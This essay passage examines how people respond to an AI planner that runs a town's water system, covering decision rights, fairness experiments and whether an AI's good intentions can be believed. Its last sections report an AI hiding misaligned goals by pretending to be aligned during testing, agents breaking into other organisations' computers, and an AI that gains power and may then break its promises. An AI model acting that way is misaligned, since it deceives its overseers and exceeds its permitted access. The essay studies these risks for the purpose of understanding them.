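In the comments, Julian Morrison wondered why people in the Culture would not choose to become Minds, since they could probably just ask. Yudkowsky agreed that they ought to grow, but growth brings back the problem of rank. Another commenter pointed out that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous. Yudkowsky suggested fencing off those who grow too fast, or slowing their experience of time so that nobody gains more ability per calendar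 year than anyone else. A later commenter replied that the slower people would still know they would always be in someone's shadow, and would resent it. The job experiments give this reply some support, since the person overshadowing them would now be a former neighbour. Enhancement might therefore make the first people to get it useful again, but worsen the loss of rank for everyone behind them.

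Morrison also doubted that the Minds were much better off than the humans. He thought a citizen of the Culture could either dabble in obsolete skills or become a Mind and work as a "celestial truck driver", and that neither was worth much. If he was right, people feel useless because their world has run out of serious problems, and removing the Minds wouldn't help. One reply was that sport, art and carving table legs are good ways to spend a life, and that Morrison had the wrong idea of what is "worthless". His objection carries less weight in a town that still has plenty to fix, where the water board's engineers would have useful work as soon as the planner stopped doing it.

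One commenter objected that people want to be responsible for their ultimate aims, but when the tap breaks they call a plumber and don't brood over their lost self-reliance. Another asked why he should care, since he would never be the main character anyway. Both comments limit the argument's scope without refuting it. Most residents of the town never wanted to plan a pipe network, so they lose nothing of this kind when a machine does it. The loss falls on people who had a role and valued it, such as the board and its engineers. A much more capable AI would affect more people, because it would also do work that makes parents, teachers and shopkeepers useful to others.

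One critic complained that Yudkowsky was only reporting his own intuitions, which probably differed from most people's. Yudkowsky replied that, with preferences this basic, he could do little more than describe the images that evoke them. His thought experiment can help readers find out what they want, but it doesn't show how many people share his preference. The disagreement among his own readers suggests that the preference is far from universal.

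### Go after AlphaGo

One commenter recalled a scene from Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a famous composer asks a Mind, a superintelligent AI, whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, probably with ease. The Mind argues that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and points out that people still climb mountains when they could take a helicopter. Professional players of the board game Go have been in a similar position to the composer's for about a decade, since AI programs overtook them.

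In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had not lost income or the right to compete, and he could still beat nearly any human opponent. But he ranked himself against the machine, which the participants in the job experiments were less inclined to do. He may have done so because he had worked since childhood to be the best, whereas few people see their job as a contest to be the best in the world.

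Other professionals kept playing, and their play improved markedly after superhuman Go programs appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found this improvement in a 2023 study that used one such program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also departed from familiar lines more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before. Some of this was surely imitation of moves the programs had shown them, but the players had to make sense of those moves and continue on their own once an opponent played something different.

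The record of moves covers only players who stayed, and it can't show whether they enjoyed themselves. If discouraged players quit, those who remain may look better as a group. Still, Go suggests that people can keep trying and improving after a machine takes the top rank. Players also remained useful, because a human contest needs human opponents and spectators will watch one even though a phone could play better. The water board's engineers can't count on that kind of usefulness, because people who turn on a tap aren't interested in who planned the pipes.

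Professional Go players still choose every move of a game without help, so their experience provides little evidence about how people respond to an AI making their decisions for them.

### What people will pay to decide

The treasurer wants control for its own sake, but someone watching him refuse to give up a decision couldn't be sure of that, because he might distrust the alternative. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised an experiment to separate the two motives.

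A player called the principal starts with the right to run a project that pays both her and another player, the agent. The project has two versions, and the players' interests conflict over which to choose. Whoever holds the right picks the version and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. More effort costs more. Both players privately commit to a version and an effort level before they know who will hold the right. The principal also sets a minimum effort for the agent. If his effort reaches that minimum, he gets the right. Otherwise, she keeps it.

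Her minimum marks the point at which she is indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. At that point, each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs: the control lottery if she runs the project, and the delegation lottery if he does. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers presented both gambles to her again without mentioning the project or the agent, and found the sure payment that she considered equal to each. If she cares only about results, the two payments should match. If she also values control, then

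value of the control lottery + value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery.

Suppose she prices the control lottery at $6 and the delegation lottery at $7. She was indifferent between them when the control lottery came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth $1 to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the difference, because it shaped both prices. A low opinion of the agent can't explain it either, because her minimum fixes the effort he must make.

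Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the delegation lotteries an average of 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries. Most participants placed a positive value on deciding, and the result held across ten versions of the game with different payoffs. This value was higher when the stakes were higher and when the interests of principal and agent were closer, so making an AI share people's aims may not weaken their wish to decide.

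This measures something Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out, how much people mind someone else deciding. AI B, the planner that raised the town's scores for bills, river and houses from 6 to 7, offered a gain of about 16.7 percent. If those scores were money, the average participant would be almost exactly indifferent between AI B and no planner. In the example for Aghion and Tirole's model, the board did 74 percent better with its planner than by hard work alone, so a premium of this size on deciding for itself would do little to deter it from using the planner. If the premium stays roughly proportional, it matters most while an AI is only a little better than people. But the participants gave up one decision in one round of a game and had another to make a few minutes later. Someone who stands to lose every important decision for good may value the last few much more.

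The experiment also mixed deciding for oneself with deciding for someone else, since the project paid both players. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) tested only deciding for oneself. Each participant first chose ten times between two gambles. One gave a 75 percent chance of 1,600 points and otherwise 600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which changed from choice to choice. A person who looked only at averages would find the gambles equally good when the prize was 2,100 points, and a more cautious person would need a bigger prize. The researchers used these choices to estimate the prize at which each participant was indifferent, then asked what she would pay to choose between those two gambles herself instead of having another person choose for her. Since she liked both gambles equally, she had reason to pay only if she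 valued making the choice itself.

Among 1,422 people online, the average payment was 5.2 percent of the expected utility at stake, about a third of the earlier figure, although the two measures differ slightly. Of these people, 53.8 percent would pay to choose for themselves, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose. The average was nearly the same among people whose answers were highly consistent and among university students in a laboratory. The preference was spread similarly across ages and incomes, so a designer couldn't easily guess who would want to decide and who would rather not.

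When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average payment fell by half. So people seem to object partly to another person choosing for them and partly to not making the choice themselves. An AI is not clearly like either a person or a coin toss. If the treasurer sees the planner as an impersonal process, like a coin toss but much better at choosing, he may give way to it more readily than to a rival. If he sees it as someone, or as speaking for the company that owns it, he may resist longer.

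Studies of why people want control suggest that a veto may not satisfy them. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to test three motives: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, also found that people value making decisions even when doing so brings them no practical benefit. She linked this to a preference for self-determination and, when losses were at stake, to a wish that others not interfere. She found no significant role for an aversion to paternalism. The treasurer may therefore be bothered more that the plan isn't his own work than that the planner thinks it knows best, and a power to reject the planner's proposals wouldn't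 make the plan his own.

Laboratory stakes are small, but people also seem to pay for control outside the laboratory. Bartling and colleagues cite research finding that entrepreneurs effectively give up earnings to work for themselves. They also mention a planned merger between the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham that failed in 1998 because the top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. The deal presumably looked good for shareholders both times, but by the second attempt he no longer had a position to lose.

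### What a designer could leave in place

An AI's designers can come closer to preserving people's right to decide than their standing or usefulness, because they choose what the system does before people make up their minds. Preserving the vote is not enough. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, warns that real authority can pass to a system that only proposes the options. The planner could instead wait for the board to draft its own plans, then work out what each would cost and point out mistakes. If the members want self-reliance, this would give them far more of it than approving a finished plan, but decisions would be slower and the town's pipes somewhat worse.

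Since more than a quarter of people would pay not to choose, it would also help to let people hand over some decisions and take them back later. This works well for a household setting its own garden sprinklers, but it is harder for the water board, where people who want to decide compete with one another and have to share the decision.

Designers have less control over rank. They can keep an AI out of contests between people, as Go tournaments do, and not give it a board seat or a minister's title. They can also offer it to everyone on the same terms, so it doesn't lift one faction above another. Residents would then probably still rank themselves mainly against each other. None of this helps someone like Lee, who wanted to be the best there was. He would have been spared only if nobody had built the AI, or perhaps if he had never learned how well it played.

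Being needed is the hardest to protect, because a more capable AI makes people's work unnecessary. If the planner left some pipes for the engineers to keep them busy, they would soon realise that they were working with its permission. Yudkowsky dismisses such arrangements as "cute little roles". But two kinds of need could survive. People often want a particular person and not just a result, as a child wants her father to come to the school play. And if the town kept some engineers in practice in case it had to switch the planner off, they would be really needed even if, like a lifeboat crew, they were seldom called out.

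## Whether the new arrangement seems fair

In the third year of the lease the river runs low, and the town has to ration water. The planner proposes eight hours of supply a day for the valley and five for the hill district, where pumping costs more, and the board approves. People on the hill might complain that five hours is too few when their neighbours get eight. They might think five hours is reasonable but say they should have been asked first. They might also be angry, and how angry would depend on whether they blamed the drought, the board, the planner or the company that owns it.

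Psychologists distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns what each party gets, from procedural fairness, which concerns how people reach a decision. Blame is a separate judgement. A householder who loses her water supply will want revenge if a spiteful official cut it off, but not if a pipe burst. Wanting a fair hearing also differs from wanting to decide. A resident who would pay nothing to set the water-rationing hours herself may still expect whoever sets them to listen to her.

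### Turning down free money

Economists often study anger at unfair shares with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people refuse offers of about a fifth of the total roughly half the time, giving up money to deny the proposer a larger amount.

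In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003), 19 people accepted or rejected offers to split $10 while in a brain scanner. Each played ten rounds with people they had just met and ten with a computer. The researchers had secretly fixed the offers, so the two sets differed only in who seemed to be making them. Each set had five even splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

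Everyone accepted the even splits. Responders refused the lowest offers much more often when they thought a person had made them:

| Offer to the responder | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 out of $10 | 47% | 16% |
| $1 out of $10 | 61% | 34% |

The paper shows the computer's refusal rates only on a graph, so the figures in the last column are inferred from its statistical tests. They are rough because each percentage is based on 38 offers. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity than the same offers from a computer in the anterior insula, a brain region that researchers associate with anger and disgust.

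But a computer has no use for the other $8. If the responder accepts its offer, no other person ends up richer than her, and refusing it would punish nobody. So we can't tell from the experiment whether people were lenient because nobody had insulted them or because nobody else was getting the larger share.

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) tried to separate people's reactions to unfair treatment from their reactions to having less than someone else. In one version of her game, a person proposed the division. In another, a random device set it, but another person would still receive the rest if the responder accepted. Responders accepted unequal divisions more often when the device set them. This suggests that people mind being treated unfairly by someone, as well as having less than someone else.

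Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, found two weaknesses in this evidence. When people made the proposals, Blount's participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned which they would be, so they had to see the game from the proposer's side. They didn't have to do this when a random device made the proposals. The second weakness is that the proposers in one condition didn't exist, and some participants may have guessed this.

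Falk and colleagues therefore ran a different game, with real people in both roles. Players A and B each start with 12 points. A can take up to 6 points from B or give up to 6, and the experimenters triple any gift. B can then reward A or punish him, and each point she spends punishing him takes three from him. Suppose A takes 6, so he has 18 and B has 6. If B then spends 2 points punishing him, he drops to 12 and she drops to 4.

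In one treatment A made his own choice, and in the other an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine it. The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier experiment, so B had no reason to expect harsher choices from the dice than from a person. When A chose for himself, none of the B players was completely selfish. With the dice, 30 percent were, keeping their points whatever the result instead of punishing or rewarding A. The others still tended to punish losses and reward gains, but less strongly. So people care about both the result and the intention behind it.

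Falk and colleagues connect this to how often politicians and business leaders like to say "there is no alternative". If a leader really had no choice, nobody can accuse her of choosing badly. An AI planner makes this defence unusually easy. The board can tell the hill district that the planner worked out the hours, as if nobody had chosen them. The defence would fail if someone leaked that the planner had produced three rationing schedules and the board had picked the one that spared the streets where most of its members live.

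Intentions affect gratitude as well as anger. In the dice game, B also gave smaller rewards for generosity that A had not chosen. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, suggests that people may expect a machine to cooperate and yet feel less obliged to cooperate in return. It describes a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, until the players learned that their partners were bots. If the hill district sees the planner as a machine, it may forgive the planner for providing five hours of water more readily than it would forgive the mayor, but it probably won't feel grateful for eight. Acquiescence would then be more likely than either resistance or endorsement.

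### When the machine works for someone

A planner that a company leases to a town is less like a pair of dice, because someone wrote its instructions and someone profits from it. There are also signs that people's leniency towards computers is easily lost.

*Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) describes an experiment in which a responder accepted or rejected a computer's or a person's offer to divide a sum among three players, including a bystander with no say. Responders accepted 53 percent of offers from computers and 52 percent from people. When an offer was unfair only to the responder, the median acceptance rate was 29 percent for computers and 33 percent for people. When it was unfair only to the bystander, the rates were 67 percent for computers and 52 percent for people, but individuals varied so widely that this gap may mean little.

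Leaving an unequal split to chance doesn't make it welcome. In *When Fairness Matters* (Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak, 2023), people chose some offers and a lottery determined others. Responders refused unequal offers more often than equal ones in every condition.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) is the experiment closest to the planner's position. Participants judged how appropriate various moves were when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played on behalf of a person. They found it just as appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model as from a human. In the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse, they judged a stingy division less acceptable from a model than from a human. So when the machine acted for somebody, the leniency seen in the earlier experiments disappeared and in one case reversed.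 These were judgements about what is appropriate, however, and people who say that refusing is fine may still take the money when offered it.

In the ultimatum game, participants also disapproved more of a model than of a human for offering the other player more than half. They seemed to hold machines more strictly than people to an even split, rather than simply expecting machines to be generous.

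The dictator game fits the hill district better than the ultimatum game does, because a town that depends on its planner can't realistically refuse a poor offer. If people generally judge machines as those participants did, they will be less forgiving of a stingy division from an indispensable AI than from an official.

A sharper test would give responders the same $2 offer from the same program twice, once with the other $8 disappearing and once with it going to the company that owned the program. None of these experiments did that. If responders rejected the offer much more often when the company profited, it would mean that people forgive software mostly because nobody profits from it, and the planner's owner couldn't count on the same forgiveness. Owners already have a motive to present an AI as independent of them, as Air Canada did with its chatbot.

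### Being asked, and being ignored

The board could keep the same rationing hours but change how it sets them, for example by inviting people from the hill to speak. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that tested whether this kind of change helps. An experimenter set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the target was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

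The late speakers felt better than the silent ones even though speaking could not change the result. Lind and his colleagues concluded that people value being heard for its own sake, as well as for the chance of a better result. This is probably because listening to someone shows that she counts. That is encouraging for a town, because the board could give people on the hill that recognition even if the planner's schedule were so good that no hearing could improve it.

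In experiments in the 1970s, Robert Folger found that giving unfairly paid people a say in the matter could backfire. If they spoke up and the pay stayed unfair, they could end up more resentful than people who had no say. He and his colleagues later called this a frustration effect, and found it when people learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair.

The two findings are compatible. A student who speaks once, about a target that seems reasonable, has little reason to suspect that the hearing is a sham, but a resident of the hill has good reason to suspect it if she attends every summer, always gets five hours, and hears her neighbours say the same things she does. So hearings might calm residents in the first dry year and infuriate them by the fifth. A very capable AI could make this worse, because if the planner has already considered everything that residents could tell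 it, honest and fake consultation will produce the same schedules, and residents will have no easy way to tell which they are getting.

### Losing a vote

AI can also make listening to people much easier. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built a system for groups making a decision together. An AI interviewer spends 45 minutes asking each person about their life and views. Voters then see a chart of small figures representing the people interviewed, arranged by how strongly the system predicts each will support a proposal. Clicking on a figure brings up a short life story and recordings of that person's voice.

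The researchers tested whether this would increase what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. They had 181 online workers in the United States vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Participants did the interview, explored the chart, did both or did neither. The software then told every participant that each decision had gone against them.

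Exploring the chart raised participants' understanding of how the decisions came about by 0.77 standard deviations, and their trust by 0.71. An increase of 0.71 would move someone from the middle of a group to above about three-quarters of it. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.34, about half as much, and the evidence for that rise was weaker. Support for the policies hardly changed. Participants seem to have gained trust in the process without deciding that the other side was right.

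People who had been interviewed by the AI felt more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but they didn't trust the decisions significantly more. The interview also seemed to weaken the effect of the chart. The chart raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but the estimates imply a rise of only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and took losing harder. That would fit Folger's results well, but it is a guess, and each of the four groups had fewer than fifty people. In a follow-up conversation, one participant admitted to judging whether anyone had listened by whether the vote went the way they wanted.

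The majorities on the chart were also artificial. The interviewees were real, but the researchers chose which ones each participant saw so that everyone would lose. A supporter of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. Participants who saw the chart still trusted the result more. A company that wanted a town to accept a schedule favouring its other customers could probably use the same kind of chart to increase the town's trust in the schedule.

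Losing these votes was also a much smaller loss than being overshadowed. The participants spent an hour or two, and no law changed. Even in a real election, the loser keeps her vote and has some chance of winning next time. A water board member who is on the winning side in four votes out of ten can lose today's vote and still expect to win about four of the next ten, so she can put up with the losses. The treasurer, who can't write a better plan than the planner's, doesn't expect to win any. Losers usually consent because they expect others to accept defeat when their turn comes, but the treasurer can't expect that of an AI that always has the best plan, because it never loses.

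A board could restore part of that bargain by continuing to decide some questions that may have no single best answer, such as how to share water between districts. The planner would then work out the downsides of each schedule, and the members would go back to winning and losing against each other.

### Explanations and appeals

Most research on how fair people find algorithms concerns decisions about one person at a time, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 such studies in 2022 and found no general answer to whether people consider algorithms fairer than human decision-makers. The answer depended on the task, the design of the system and the people judging it.

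*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) briefly surveys earlier work and cites research showing that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour. It also cites evidence that people's past experiences affect their judgements, especially if they feel they have suffered from bias. People on the hill who already think the town neglects them would then be quicker to see neglect in the planner's schedule.

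Tong and colleagues also tested whether the reason for an unequal result changes how fair it looks. They told 85 people about an imaginary AI system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Sometimes they also said how accurate a model was when trained on data from only one race, and how much data each race had supplied. Participants then rated three versions of the final system. One had the higher of the two original accuracies for both races, one had the average for both, and one kept the original gap.

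Participants preferred equal accuracy across groups when they knew of no existing gap, but often judged it fairer to preserve a gap they could see. They found a gap more acceptable if they thought it arose because one group's cancers were harder to detect, and less acceptable if they blamed skewed data collection. The researchers recruited mainly through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so many participants probably knew more than most people about why a model performs unevenly, and people without that background might just want equal treatment.

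The hill district would probably respond to reasons in a similar way. Five hours may seem fair if the reason is the cost of pumping water uphill, but unfair if the planner underestimates the hill's needs because the company installed most of its meters in the valley. Since an honest explanation would hurt a planner with bad reasons, the company has a motive to explain the schedule only when the reasons are good. Residents may therefore need someone outside the company who can demand an explanation.

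In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an algorithm that decided on loan applications, and tested the effects of explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations made people think they had received fair information, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The board mainly looks over the planner's proposals and signs them, so it may do little to make the arrangement seem fair. It might do more for its reputation by hearing appeals from people on the hill.

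Participants in the losers' consent experiment asked for similar things. Several wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and one said that majority support was not in itself a reason. Others wanted to revise proposals or vote again. Participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise people's views but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

Appeals need a real chance of succeeding, however. If the planner checked every appeal against its own schedule and confirmed the schedule each time, residents would soon treat the appeals office the way Folger's participants treated their useless say over pay. The board could instead have a person decide appeals, with a reserve of, say, 2 percent of the town's water to hand out. The reserve would make the planner's schedule slightly less efficient, but it would let someone with a dialysis machine at home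 get a sixth hour of supply by asking for it. An appeal like this might matter for people's freedom as well as for how fair they find the schedule.

### What Hollywood's writers accepted

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. Writers already had a strong bargaining position and a contract to renegotiate, so they could say in some detail what they wanted. Before the strike, the guild asked for limits on the use of AI in writing. The studios refused and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. The meetings would have let writers speak with no promise that anything would change, and the guild publicised the offer as an example of how little the studios would give.

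Under the contract that ended the 148-day strike, a studio can't count AI as a writer or treat text that an AI produces as source material, the category for novels and other works that a script adapts. A studio must tell a writer if material it hands over came from an AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require a writer to. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI systems on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

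The terms on source material protected both credit and pay. Without them, a studio could have used an AI to write a poor first draft and then hired a writer to fix it. The writer would have received the lower fee for a rewrite and shared the credit, or lost the rights that go with an original script, even after replacing almost all of the draft. Under the terms, a writer who starts from an AI's draft counts as the first writer.

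Writers also gained some control over their own work, since nobody can make them use the software, but much less over AI in the industry. The contract did not ban studios from using AI, nor did it settle the dispute over training, which may affect how good the software becomes more than any other dispute. Still, 99 percent of voting members approved the contract.

The writers voted on the whole package at once, including higher minimum pay, better payments for streaming and rules on how many writers a series must employ. The result therefore doesn't show that credit and pay won them over, or that control over the technology mattered less. A writer who cared only about streaming payments and one who cared only about AI would both have voted yes. Most had also gone almost five months without writing income, so some probably disliked the AI terms and voted for them to get back to work.

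The contract is better evidence of the conditions under which writers would work alongside AI than of whether they welcomed it. They asked for a guarantee that AI would not reduce their fees or take their credit, and for the right to refuse to use it themselves. They could get these terms because in 2023 the studios had no other way to get usable scripts. The writers had just been on strike for 148 days, and in ultimatum game terms they were responders whose refusal left both sides with nothing.

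## Whether the AI's good intentions can be believed

Hollywood's writers could rely on the studios' promises partly because they could strike again when the contract ran out. The water board will have no similar leverage once its engineers have retired. Suppose the planner promises that the hill district will never get less than five hours of water a day. The board has to decide whether the planner means it, and whether it would still keep its word in fifteen years, when nobody could force it to. Even a sincere planner might fail to convince the board on either point, and the board would then have the same reason to get rid of it as if it were lying.

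### How little good behaviour proves

The treasurer thinks it equally likely that the planner is sincere or deceptive. A sincere planner tries to serve the town and produces a decent plan 99 percent of the time, because it sometimes makes an honest mistake. A deceptive one has some other aim, but it mostly hides this and produces a decent plan 95 percent of the time. The treasurer then sees one decent plan. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the probability that the planner is sincere is now

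(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

He has learned almost nothing, because a sincere planner and a deceptive one would probably have done the same. A long record would help if a deceptive planner cheated at random, one time in twenty, but even then he would need to see 56 decent plans in a row to become 91 percent sure that the planner was sincere. A clever deceiver would choose when to cheat. If it behaved perfectly until the engineers retired, every decent plan before then would make him very slightly less sure of its sincerity, since only a sincere planner makes innocent mistakes.

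Bad behaviour is much more informative than good behaviour. With the original figures, a deceptive planner is five times as likely as an honest one to produce a bad plan, so one bad plan cuts his belief from 50 percent to 17. It would take about 39 decent plans to bring it back to 50.

The same arithmetic applies to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Both reported that during tests, their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computers without permission. How much this should reduce belief in an AI's sincerity depends on how much more likely a deceptive agent is to do such a thing than a sincere one that is careless or too eager to finish its task. If both are equally likely to do it, the incidents are no evidence of hidden motives, though they are still evidence that the companies could not reliably contain their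 own systems. Reporting such a failure harms a company's reputation, so a company that does it deserves slightly more trust, though less so if the victim has already gone public.

An AI's good behaviour when little is at stake may also be a poor guide to how it will behave when the stakes are high. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played opposing states and could signal one move but make another. At low levels of escalation, Anthropic's model Claude did what it had signalled 84 percent of the time. At middle levels it did so only 27 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the time it went further than it had signalled. An opponent who learned to trust Claude's signals early in a crisis would have been badly surprised later. Bluffing is part of such a game, so these results don't show how Claude treats the people it works for. But they suggest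 that the board shouldn't infer too much from years of well-planned pipe repairs about how the AI would handle a severe drought.

### Signals a deceiver can't afford

The treasurer needs a test that a deceptive planner would probably fail. If a sincere planner passes 99 percent of the time and a deceptive one only 10 percent, a pass raises his confidence that the planner is sincere from 50 percent to 91 percent, and a failure lowers it to about 1 percent.

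A deceiver might fail because it can't do what the test requires, or because it would have to give up too much to do it. In the second case, passing is a costly signal, which means it reveals good intentions because a party with bad intentions wouldn't accept the sacrifice.

A show of good faith is convincing only if it would cost a deceiver much more than an honest party. Suppose the software company spends $1 million on a park for the town. An honest company expects to earn $2 million from being trusted, and one that plans to hold the water supply to ransom expects $20 million. Both can afford the park, the dishonest one more easily. The board would learn more if the company spent the $1 million on keeping the town's engineers in practice and the pumps ready to run by hand, because a dishonest company would then lose its ransom too.

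Kydd's (2000) model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* shows that costly signals can reassure states that distrust each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, a government that wants peace might pull its troops back from a border and accept the exposure, while one planning an invasion would want to keep them there. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts.

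But a signal may not persuade the people it is meant for. *Price of Peace* (2020) used survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to study how Americans respond to costly signals. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. If people in the town respond similarly, the money for the engineers would delight the chair, who already likes the planner, and leave the treasurer about as suspicious as before.

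In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) use a formal model to argue that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative narrative, which earlier theorists had dismissed as cheap talk. This depends on hostile plans being hard to hide, as they are for a government that must keep thousands of officials quiet. An AI with no staff to leak its plans might hide them with almost no effort, so its friendly words would be less reassuring.

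### What an AI or its developer could offer

Accepting outside inspection is a natural way for a developer to signal good intentions, because a developer with something to hide has more to lose from it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI inspectors could one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to declared limits, to avoid leaking commercial or military secrets. Everyone relying on the report would have to trust the inspector, which is itself an AI. That might be easier than trusting the original system, since an inspector can be a much simpler program and both sides could help build it.

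A developer could also accept limits on what its AI can do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change someone's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove an option. A fine for cutting off the hill district would be a soft device, while a valve that only the board's staff could close would be a hard one. The fine works only while somebody can collect it, so the valve would protect better against a planner that was going to become more powerful.

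An AI would find it harder to give up resources of its own. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, so if it gave up half its computers, the owner would bear the loss. Software is also easy to copy, so an AI that deleted itself from a data centre to show restraint would have trouble proving that it had no copy elsewhere.

A party that can make its promises believable can usually make its threats believable too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI could earn trust by committing to erase any private information it receives, but warns that the same ability enables extortion and brinkmanship. A planner that could bind itself never to cut off the hill could perhaps also bind itself to cut off the whole town if the board cancelled the lease. The board should therefore prefer devices that only restrict the planner, such as the valve, over giving it a general power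 to make binding commitments.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can look inside an AI model for evidence that it means well, which no one can do with a politician. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system as it produces an answer, could in principle provide the kind of test the treasurer needs, because a deceptive AI can choose its words but may not be able to disguise the processes that lead to them.

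*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a real case of this sort of deception. Anthropic deliberately made a misaligned version of Claude to see whether it would hide its unwanted goals during safety testing. The model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed. Behavioural tests alone would do little to expose an AI that reasoned this way in secret.

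Researchers can identify some of the patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, and can sometimes change the model's behaviour by altering them. This helps them notice warning signs and check suspicions. Certifying that a model has no hidden aim is much harder, because the aim might lie in a part that nobody understands yet.

It is also hard to find out how good such a test is. To know that only 10 percent of deceptive AIs pass, someone has to try it on AIs already known to be deceptive. Researchers can train some, as Anthropic did, but an AI that became deceptive without anyone intending it might hide its aims differently. If half of such AIs could pass, a pass would raise the treasurer's belief only to 66 percent, not 91, and he could not know which figure was right.

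In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that conflict with AIs is especially likely, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret, their capabilities are hard to measure, and people and AIs analyse information differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AIs might develop interpretability tools that make commitments verifiable. For now, an interpretability result is best treated as one more piece of evidence, which is stronger if someone other than the developer produced it.

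### A promise from someone who will soon be stronger

Even if the treasurer could be sure that the planner wished the town well today, he would still have to wonder how it would act once it no longer needed the board's consent. Political scientists have studied this worry in connection with war.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the puzzle with a country that has an 80 percent chance of beating another. The two should be able to divide the disputed goods in roughly that proportion and avoid the damage. Fearon found two main reasons why they might fail. Each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and have a motive to bluff. Or both may prefer a deal to war but be unable to trust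 each other to keep it, which is called a commitment problem.

Imagine the rulers of a country in which an AI is growing stronger every year. If they try to shut it down now, they will succeed with probability 0.7, and the struggle will cost them 0.2 of what is at stake. They can therefore expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The AI offers them 0.6 if they leave it alone, but they will receive this only once it is so strong that it could safely give them nothing. If q is the probability that it will keep its word, they should accept only if

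0.6q > 0.5,

which means that q must be more than five-sixths, or about 83 percent. Rulers who are 80 percent sure of the AI will attack it. Yet the deal would have left the AI with 0.4, and it can expect at most 0.3 from the fight, so both sides lose by it. A sincere AI suffers the same attack as a treacherous one.

If a sincere AI always keeps its word, the test that a deceptive AI passes only 10 percent of the time would have prevented this fight by making the rulers 91 percent sure that the AI was sincere. If they had instead seen one more instance of ordinary good behaviour, they would have been only 51 percent sure and would have attacked.

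A more generous offer helps only up to a point. Even if the AI promised the rulers everything, they would have to be more than 50 percent sure that it would keep its word before they accepted. The AI would also gain more by breaking a bigger promise, so the offer might become less believable as it grew.

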